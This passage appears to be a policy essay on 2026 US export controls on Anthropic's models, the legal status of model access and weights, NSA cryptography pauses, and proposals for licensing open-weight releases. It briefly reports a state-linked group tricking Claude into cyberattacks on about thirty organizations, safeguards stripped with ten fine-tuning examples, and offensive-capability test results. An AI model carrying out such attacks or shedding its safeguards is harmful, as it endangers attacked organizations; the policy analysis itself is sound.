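The dispute was about what officials should compare a model with. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two approaches. Under the first, a government considers how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do, which other writers call the model's marginal risk. Anthropic and the security specialists used this approach in their arguments. Under the second, the government controls any model with a dangerous ability, whether or not others have that ability.

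Hoefer thinks the second approach is stronger than its critics admit, because a government can't take an ability back once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Admiral Inman made a similar argument about cryptography papers in 1979. But the second approach justifies controls on nearly every advanced model, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, foreign hackers could have switched to it immediately.

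This selective treatment made some people suspect a grudge. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A court had temporarily blocked that label. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order when it came. That is some evidence of hostility, though Amazon had also given officials a real report to act on. Because Commerce never published its reasoning, outsiders could not tell how much the hostility or the report influenced the order.

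### Partners first, then everyone

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which said that safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners", named in an attached list, to use Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic said that the approved organizations operated and defended critical infrastructure. The letter kept the controls on Fable 5, so for four more days some large organizations could use the more capable model while the public could not use the weaker one. Releasing the more capable model first makes sense if the government worried mainly about who was using the models.

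Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, and customers began regaining access the next day.

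The order therefore seems to have succeeded in making a company negotiate. It is much harder to say whether it prevented any attack. It overreached badly as an export control, because it cut off Americans it was never meant to cover and allies who posed no obvious threat.

### Is an answer an export?

When a customer in Toronto queries a model on a server in the United States, the customer receives text and the model's weights stay on the server. Commerce could require a licence only if this counted as an export, and its lawyers had never before claimed that it did.

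Commerce cited two legal grounds. The first, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is too great a risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in listed countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. The order also covered citizens of every other country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The second ground, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Both grounds depend on the company exporting something.

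A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, so the case against the order depends largely on what counts as a release. Fable's users never see its weights, design or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

Cloud computing is the closest precedent. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that using software remotely on someone else's computer was not an export, provided nobody transferred the technology or the source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies had relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access. This suggests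 that members thought BIS lacked that power, although legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt.

The Commerce Department's best argument for treating access to a model as an export may be distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign companies, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. If a rival can reproduce a model's abilities from enough of its answers, giving access comes closer to handing over the technology.

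The Harvard essay replies with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can hardly read. A determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it, but the regulations still don't count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so preventing it would justify limits on customers who ask that many, and perhaps checks on who they are, but it is a weak reason to cut off someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

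Rozenshtein also raised the possibility that some individual answers are exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a working attack program might qualify. Anthropic does release its models' answers to users. But this theory covers only dangerous answers, and it would support a ban on all access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop them, which was the fact in dispute. Commerce's order was also about the models, and it did not name any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

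On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded Commerce's legal authority. A week later Commerce withdrew the requirement the company had challenged. By doing so, the government avoided a ruling and remained free to claim the same authority over the next model. Something similar happened in 2000, when the government issued new encryption rules before a larger panel of judges could hear Daniel Bernstein's case.

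### Access and possession

Much of the confusion in June came from treating two kinds of access to a model as one. A foreign national may get a copy of the model's weights, or only answers from a computer the company controls, and each kind of access needs its own rules.

| What a foreign user gets | Position under the export rules | Can the company take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of a closed model's weights | Probably a release of technology | No |
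| Answers from a hosted model | A service under past practice, an export under the June letter | It can close the account |
| Weights that the company has published | Exempt | No |

Rozenshtein argued that model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. A control on weights would hardly have affected Anthropic's customers, who never receive them, but it would have applied to the company's foreign researchers and might have kept out some of the people needed to repair the safeguards. Over time, it would make hiring abroad harder for American companies.

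The June order was strictest where the company had the most control after release. Anthropic could monitor how people used Fable, change its safeguards and close accounts, and it switched the model off within hours of receiving Commerce's letter. If Anthropic had published the weights instead, the exemption would have applied and no order could have recovered the copies.

### Are weights speech?

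It is unclear whether the government could require a licence before anyone publishes weights. Courts in the Bernstein and Junger cases treated encryption source code as speech protected by the First Amendment, although the Bernstein opinion is no longer binding. No appeals court has decided whether weights deserve the same protection.

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that the First Amendment generally doesn't protect publishing weights. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but even a skilled engineer can't read meaning from weights without running the model or analysing it by computer. Weights are mainly used to make a machine do something, like object code, which the Ninth Circuit judges in Bernstein's case expressly left out of their ruling.

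Rozenshtein argues that model weights don't become speech just because people publish them for others to study and improve, even though this might be seen as a kind of scientific exchange. The argument comes from Orin Kerr, the law professor who also wrote about the meaning of "access" in hacking laws. Giving someone a padlock to take apart is an excellent way to teach him how it works, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. If it did, almost any object would count as speech, and so would robbing a bank to show someone how to do it.

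Rozenshtein makes some exceptions. Publishing weights as a protest against AI regulation would express a message. Users may also have a right to use AI models, but hundreds of millions of them do so through companies' servers and don't need the weights.

Others think weights have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, contends that language models are made from human expression and can themselves count as "pure speech", which would subject any restriction to the strictest test that courts apply. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* answers that a chatbot's output is often nobody's opinion. For example, ChatGPT may say that Paul is the best Beatle when everyone at OpenAI disagrees. The article still holds that the First Amendment has some bearing on weights and outputs, so a badly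 written law could be unconstitutional.

EFF, which had backed Bernstein, responded to the June order with its old slogan that code is speech, and argued that freedom of expression requires access to tools such as language models. The slogan doesn't fit the facts very well, because Anthropic was not trying to publish code and the government was not stopping it from doing so. Customers could argue instead that the order kept information from them, and Legion LegalTech made a version of that claim. EFF's stronger objection was that officials had imposed the controls on their own, without clear or fair standards.

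The most recent appeals court ruling on code came on 12 February 2026, in an eight-year dispute between New Jersey and Defense Distributed, a company that distributes files for making guns on 3D printers. The Third Circuit agreed that code can be protected speech, but held that the company had not brought enough facts to show that its own code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). Weights control what a computer does, much as a gun file controls what a printer does. Under the court's approach, a company that wanted to publish weights would probably have to prove that people use them to communicate. A university laboratory releasing a small model for other researchers to study might prove this more easily than a company releasing a commercial product.

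Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even if courts did protect weights, they think a licensing system for releases could survive as an "administrative prior restraint", which courts allow if it has proper procedures, though they expect it to need a new law from Congress. Such a law may still be hard to defend in court, since Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

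In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Ninth Circuit's objections to the old encryption rules suggest what these protections might be. The court objected that the rules had vague grounds, no deadlines and no court review. A licensing law that fixed those three faults would be fairer whatever judges decided about speech, and less likely to be struck down just when the government needed it. The June letter had the same faults, and it also came without a published reason.

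### Testing before release

The executive order of 2 June lets companies choose whether to give the government a new model for cybersecurity testing 30 days before they release it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was already testing models under agreements with the main laboratories, and had examined what some models could do with their safeguards removed.

The government therefore had people who could assess a model, but it had not said which findings would lead to which restrictions. The administration had not published its framework by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models the system covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments.

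It was also unclear how voluntary the system was. On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It had given officials the partners' names and described the arrangement as a short-term step. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examined unreleased ones more thoroughly than the public knew.

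The voluntary review of cryptography papers that began in 1981 was much less demanding, because an author who disagreed with the NSA could still publish. A company in 2026 could refuse in theory, but it had seen Commerce take a competitor's product off the market in an afternoon. The new system's secrecy also makes it harder to judge. The NSA reported challenging nine of about 200 papers, but there is no such count for models.

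### The NSA and code-breaking

In December 2026 the NSA's old dispute with cryptographers returned in nearly the same form. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their AI was advancing much faster than expected in mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. One fear was that China might steal the results.

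*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report in Geo News, relied on two anonymous sources. It reported that Anthropic had held off on AI-powered cryptography work since October, that Google's had come to a standstill in November, and that the NSA was considering longer-lasting rules. Researchers at AI companies would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography, commercial users would find it harder to look for weaknesses in ciphers, and the agency would be the first to see any significant code-breaking findings. That last proposal covers findings and would not by itself give the NSA early access to models. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

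The NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing AI, Barrett reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026).

The NSA has a better case for delay than it had in 1981. Inman wanted weaknesses kept quiet partly so that foreign governments would keep using bad ciphers. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and American technology companies announced that one or more important methods of encryption were weaker than people had believed, and the agency urged organizations to move to stronger ones. OpenAI and Anthropic said three days later that their discoveries posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. A pause that gives banks and browser makers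 time to switch protects people who would otherwise be exposed. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the government was right to decide how such research proceeds. But an agency that sees every finding first could exploit some before anyone else knew about them, and outsiders could not check.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. OpenAI and Anthropic had found the weaknesses independently, which supports his view, since a third laboratory could presumably find them too. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. Delay is more useful if the replacement of old encryption moves faster than foreign research, and nobody outside the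 agencies and companies could estimate either speed well.

Under the 1981 scheme, the NSA reviewed only finished papers, so it did not interfere with the research itself. The reported pause stopped work before there was anything to review. Some foreign cryptographers at American companies might find their own results classified and be forbidden to read them. Mark and Scher think courts would presume a system for classifying research unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. George Davida, who dissented from the 1981 scheme, had warned that voluntary review might lead to compulsory review. In cryptography the scheme stayed voluntary, and most of the researchers were professors who could publish without the NSA's consent. But the companies that paused in 2026 needed the government's permission to sell their models abroad, or had reason since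 June to think they might need it.

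## Which lessons hold for open-weight AI models

The June 2026 order covered two models whose weights Anthropic had never published. That month a Chinese company gave away a model that performed almost as well as the best American ones, and American export rules did not apply to it. Since then people have compared limits on open models to the failed limits on encryption, laws against hacking tools, and the late, expensive removal of Chinese telephone equipment. Each comparison fits some features of open-weight models but is misleading about others.

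### Six features

| Feature | Encryption in the 1990s | Hacking tools | Open-weight models in 2026 | Better precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Almost free | Almost free | Almost free, though large models are costly to run | Encryption |
| Making one | One programmer | One programmer | A huge training run, then cheap changes | Neither |
| Use | Mainly defence | Attack and defence | Attack and defence | Hacking tools |
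| Foreign supply | Patchy at first | Plentiful | Plentiful, mostly Chinese | Encryption, but the supply is better now |
| Recall or repair | No recall, but users can switch | No recall, but owners can repair the flaw | No recall, and repair helps only against some harms | Hacking tools for cyberattacks, neither for biology |
| Worst case | Lost intelligence, hidden criminals | Power cuts, a hospital without test results | Possibly a biological weapon | Neither |

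A published model is as easy to copy as PGP was. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI of China introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At four bits each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, about a three-hour download on a gigabit line. Running the model is harder because it needs a rack of specialized chips, whereas PGP ran on a home computer. Smaller models don't need that hardware, and Vinicius Santana Gomes notes in *The Open Weight Paradox* (a paper, not the LessWrong essay of the same title) that people already run compressed versions of them on ordinary PCs.

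Making a leading AI model takes far more resources than writing the encryption program PGP, which Philip Zimmermann did alone with methods that others had published in a few pages of mathematics. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced models grows two to three and a half times a year, and that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run them. A government can therefore list most of the organizations that could train such a model, whereas no official could have listed most of the people able to write encryption software. That advantage mostly disappears once the weights are public, because altering a model costs very little. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. They did this to a closed model through OpenAI's customization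 service, so open models are not the only ones with this weakness.

Encryption mainly protects people, and the export controls left many Americans less secure, but a model that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, recounts how Anthropic's Mythos found hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser and decades-old flaws in widely used free software. Such a list would be useful to both Firefox's programmers and thieves. British security testers raised the same problem in 2006 over the new offence of supplying hacking tools.

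Open models already face the foreign competition that opponents of the encryption controls warned about. According to an article in Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the model of their choice, in late 2024, and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models there in 2026. The 2026 figure excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it overstates the Chinese share of the whole market. The supply of Chinese models may also shrink, since Beijing has reportedly considered keeping the most advanced ones within the country.

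Nobody can recall published weights, but defenders can still reduce some of the harm. An attack on a flaw in a mail program, for example, fails against anyone who has fixed the flaw, though many organizations are slow to do so. Published hacking tools are therefore a better precedent for AI-assisted cyberattacks than for biological attacks. The closest biological equivalent to a software fix is a vaccine, which takes months at best to develop and distribute.

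The officials who restricted encryption feared losing intelligence and letting criminals hide their messages. People who want limits on open weights fear something much worse, above all that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. Neither precedent helps to judge that fear. The only comparable fear in the 1980s was that a hacker might accidentally start a nuclear war, as nearly happens in *WarGames*, and no hacker came close to doing so.

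### How much an open model adds

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor them. It judged them by marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. That is still the right test, but the conclusion is out of date because the models it considered are now obsolete.

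The best evidence on biology comes from a trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the Internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the Internet group finished the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did a little better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered the novices or helped them substantially.

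So models of mid-2025 did not give novices the skills of virologists. The trial is weaker evidence about people with some training, who might get more out of the same advice, and models have improved a lot since. According to its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds for biology, which concerns known kinds of weapon. The trial's results came out about six months after the experiment ended, and by then better models were available. Anyone who waits for a trial of this quality before deciding about a particular model will therefore decide too late.

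The evidence on cyberattacks is much stronger. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company's network to completing more than half of it, at a cost of about £65 an attempt. The simulated attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. In a real campaign in 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked the company's Claude model into attacking about thirty organizations and doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A few of the intrusions succeeded, though the model also produced false results that its operators had to check.

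That campaign used a closed model, and Anthropic detected it because the work ran through its service. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes a more recent case in South Korea, where someone broke into several of the largest banks and other financial institutions within days, in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so an attacker can run them without any company monitoring their use.

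Open models still trailed closed ones in July, according to British and American government tests. The testers compared the open model Kimi K3 with leading closed models after switching off the closed models' safeguards.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
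| Complete runs of that attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker, but it is more useful to a criminal than the comparison suggests, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary customer of a closed model has to get past the safeguards first. The result was also soon out of date. According to the House committee, an American developer reported in September that the newest open model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete attack programs about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

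Estimates of the wider gap depend on the measure used. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel put the lag at about 15 per cent of performance in *Can open weight models ever be safe*. R Street found Zhipu's earlier GLM 5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models, at roughly a fifth of the price. For hacking, the best figure seems to be about five months, but it rests on one developer's report.

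None of this shows how much damage open models have done. The FBI's count of complaints that mention AI does not separate open models from closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that the AI-run campaigns so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched software, so attackers could have done much of the harm without AI. The 414s got into Los Alamos by exploiting the same kinds of weaknesses.

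### The ban debate of 2026

In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of extracting an American model's abilities through distillation. He said it had used a platform designed to evade detection and had accessed restricted Nvidia servers through Thailand. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put sanctions "on the table" within hours. The administration was considering limits on open-weight models generally or on Chinese ones.

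Nvidia, which sells chips used to run these models, organized an open letter against such limits. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. Anthropic did not sign but said it opposed a ban. Masnick (2026), who writes the technology blog Techdirt, argued that Anthropic's conditions would ban everything that made open models good. No general ban followed. In September, a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

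Some critics of the ban thought the industry had won too much. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* called a ban a terrible idea but argued that publishing a model's weights should not exempt its developer from reducing foreseeable risks. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, wanted the same mandatory safety tests for every model, wherever it came from.

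On 20 November John Moolenaar of Michigan and Andrew Garbarino of New York, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published a report on the American use of Chinese models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) counts 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, a list of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

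The chairmen's main precedent was Huawei. Congress heard warnings about its network equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and removing it later required a $5 billion programme. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, also sees Huawei's strategy in the way China gives away model weights and sells products around them. The comparison holds for the low price and the slow official response. It holds less well for dependence, because a phone network needs its supplier's parts and updates, whereas a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it if China stops cooperating. The company would still miss later versions, and the committee reports that some new licences already make large commercial users negotiate separate agreements.

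The report mixes two dangers that need different rules. A bar on federal use may reduce dependence and the risk of hidden faults in a model, and it is easy to justify because the government can choose its suppliers without making anyone a criminal. It does nothing about the South Korean attacker, because it covers only federal use. The committee also acknowledged that people can modify and rename a model until its origin is hard to trace, so the bar will depend heavily on the list of components.

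### What the EU asks of open models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not require anyone to get permission before publishing weights. It imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Providers of open models are exempt from most of the paperwork but must still follow copyright law and summarize their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned American Diffusion Rule. Developers of such models, open or closed, must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

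A developer can do all that before release, but Gomes finds a gap in the rules for people who modify a model afterwards. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who retrains a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, which usually means it took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 calculations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. The House committee says that stripping safeguards costs a few thousand dollars. That would buy very roughly 2,000 hours on an advanced chip, or 7 × 10^21 calculations, which is less than 1/400 of the threshold. The rule therefore doesn't cover the change regulators fear most, although it also exempts thousands of people who make harmless adjustments.

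*Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares the EU, the United States, China and Britain and finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

### The encryption mistake again?

Opponents of restrictions on weights argue that a government can control a product but not the ability it contains. R Street's main evidence is that, within weeks of Anthropic limiting Mythos to selected defenders, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle reported comparable results on the same programs by running several older open models together. Aisle described these models as "a thousand adequate detectives". Later, the Commerce Department's 18-day block on Fable and Mythos helped Chinese developers and showed foreign customers that Washington could shut off American models.

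Gomes adds that restrictions push people towards services nobody supervises. In a 2025 survey of 302 security leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that their staff used forbidden AI tools. Controls on AI chips led to smuggling, and a single network smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips.

These are good reasons to expect evasion, but they don't show that restrictions achieve nothing. Vidoc and Aisle had an easier job because they searched programs in which Anthropic had already shown there were flaws, and finding a flaw falls short of building a working attack. The smuggled chips were a small part of a very large trade. In the 1990s plenty of people evaded the encryption controls, but the controls still delayed strong encryption for years. That delay mostly harmed people who needed protection, and a limit on models that find flaws would partly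 harm the same kind of people.

### Control before publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, but thinks export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoints are a company's unpublished weights and the chips that train and run models, which are both scarce, unlike encryption software.

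Whether chip controls have worked is disputed. The Lawfare article calls them a cautionary tale, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) concludes that such controls can no longer determine who leads. But nobody knows how quickly China would have caught up if it had had unlimited access to chips, and if Kratsios is right, Moonshot still needed American chips.

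Gomes, who opposes restrictions on weights, would put safeguards into the hardware. Chips could keep verifiable records of what they run and limit very large jobs that nobody has accounted for. The closest precedent is the Clipper chip, which is discouraging because users could defeat its check and few people bought it. Records of large training jobs would be less intrusive than copies of everyone's encryption keys, and governments have more influence over chips than they had over telephones because only a few companies make them. The safeguards would still have to withstand years of attacks by the hardware's owners, and they would not cover chips already sold.

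### Laws already on the books

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general laws on fraud, injury, contract and crime can handle AI as they handled earlier inventions. He thinks new technology tends to set off wonder, then fear, then legislation, a pattern he explains with Stanley Cohen's idea of moral panic. In his account, lawmakers write rules before they understand the technology, large companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and revising them later is slow. His case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

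The act's vague wording and steady expansion support his argument, as does prosecutors' confidence in 1982 that older laws would cover most cases. His argument is weaker for cases that no older law covered, such as the Prestel break-in and the ILOVEYOU worm. General law also takes effect after the harm and depends on the courts being able to reach the person responsible. A developer in Beijing or an anonymous attacker may have nothing to fear from an American negligence claim, and damages would not undo a pandemic.

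Courts could achieve more with domestic developers. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* proposes applying each rule to whoever controls the decision, just as carmakers are responsible for the car and drivers for their driving. A developer would then be responsible for what it tested and released, and a bank for the agent it connected to its accounts. The proposal would reserve blocking a release for rare cases.

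### Acting before the evidence is in

Admiral Inman's argument for acting before an irreversible publication is stronger when the danger is a weapon, because a government that waited for proof would be waiting for an attack. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that the stakes of openness rise as models improve, because users can retrain the same weights for a customer service bot or an automated cyberattack. The House chairmen concluded from the cases of Huawei and Chinese drones that "the warning came early" and the response came far too late.

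The benefit of an American ban on publishing a model depends on how soon a foreign company would publish an equally capable one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a published model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives a year. If the foreign model would come out five months later, the ban would prevent about 400 expected deaths, so controls can be well worth having even when foreign companies will catch up. If the foreign model is already out, the ban would prevent almost no deaths.

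Hong and colleagues' trial can't supply the one-in-a-thousand figure, and an official who may assume any figure can justify any ban. Inman's secret examples created roughly the same problem in 1980. The case for acting first is therefore strongest where the harm is severe, the model is ahead of anything already published, and tests can at least show that the ability exists.

### A licence for publishing weights

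Suppose Congress took up a bill to require a licence from the Commerce Department before anyone publishes the weights of a model whose hacking or biological abilities exceed a set threshold. At the start of December 2026, no bill before Congress did exactly this, but some came close. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, with federal law overriding the states'. In the House, the SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the act as a floor on which states could build. Its sponsors released draft text on 2 December, according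 to Targeted News Service. An emergency power of this kind would work against an open model only if the government used it before publication.

Sponsors of the hypothetical bill could point to measured hacking abilities and to the South Korean break-ins. Both are better evidence than the five anonymous answers behind Congress's 1986 figures. For biology, they would have one trial with no significant result and the developers' own assessments. Setting the threshold would be harder. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of 41 browser flaws, and the best earlier open model scored 24 per cent. If models simply passed or failed each task, a score of 32 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the test can't reliably separate the two. A law that set the threshold at 28 per cent would treat them differently largely by chance. The bill should require several tests and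 a clear margin.

A licensing rule should also compare a model with what people can already download. The Diffusion Rule had a version of this comparison for closed models. The LessWrong essay *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes Commerce's reason for leaving published weights alone in 2025, which was that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks". If the rule compared models this way, an American company could publish one that only matched Zhipu's latest without a licence. A developer would need a licence only to publish a model that was dangerous in a new way.

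Congress never defined "authorization" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and leaving "publish" undefined in a law on open-weight models could cause as much trouble. A sensible definition would cover making weights available to the general public when they are not already public. A looser one would give different results in ordinary cases.

| Conduct | "Publish" left undefined | Narrow definition |
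|---|---|---|
| A company posts a new model above the threshold | Licence | Licence |
| It gives the weights to 20 hospitals that agree not to share them | Unclear | No licence |
| A student posts a retrained copy of a public model | Probably a licence | Only if the copy passes the threshold and beats anything already public |
| A website hosts a Chinese model that is already public | Probably a licence | No licence |
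| A professor publishes a paper on training methods | Unclear | No licence |

The fourth row also shows the bill's largest gap. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether anyone could carry out a ban on open weights. An American licence can't stop Moonshot from publishing its models in China. Making American websites remove them would inconvenience honest users more than attackers, who can download the same files from a foreign site.

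**Intent.** The bill should punish anyone who publishes weights knowing that the model is above the threshold, or who recklessly avoids finding out. If it covered only knowing publication, a company could avoid liability by never testing. The bill must also say which element of the offense each mental state applies to, because the court in *Morris* had to decide this for a single "intentionally". A company whose weights are stolen has not published them, though poor security might justify a separate civil penalty. Civil penalties would be enough for most violations, with criminal charges reserved for people who falsify or hide test results.

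Academics study model weights to learn how models work and how to make them safer, and most university models would fall far below the bill's threshold. For the rest, the bill needs the free-speech protections that Vagle recommends. It should state narrow grounds for refusal and give the department 30 days to decide. If the department doesn't answer in time, the request should count as approved, as under the encryption rules of 2000. A judge should be able to review any refusal, and the government should have to prove the danger, as Inman offered to do in 1980.

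A licensed developer might also get some legal protection in return for its testing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour for open weights. Any such protection would have to be limited, or the developer would have no reason to worry about risks the tests had missed.

The encryption controls lasted nine years after PGP appeared, partly because nothing forced the government to reconsider. Open models are perhaps five months behind closed ones in hacking, so a fixed threshold could be out of date within half a year. The law should require the department to compare the threshold with the best published models every six months, and it should expire after two years unless Congress renews it. Before that vote, the department should publish how many licences people sought, how many it refused and how soon a comparable foreign model appeared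 after each refusal. If the foreign models usually appeared within weeks, Congress should let the licensing requirement lapse.
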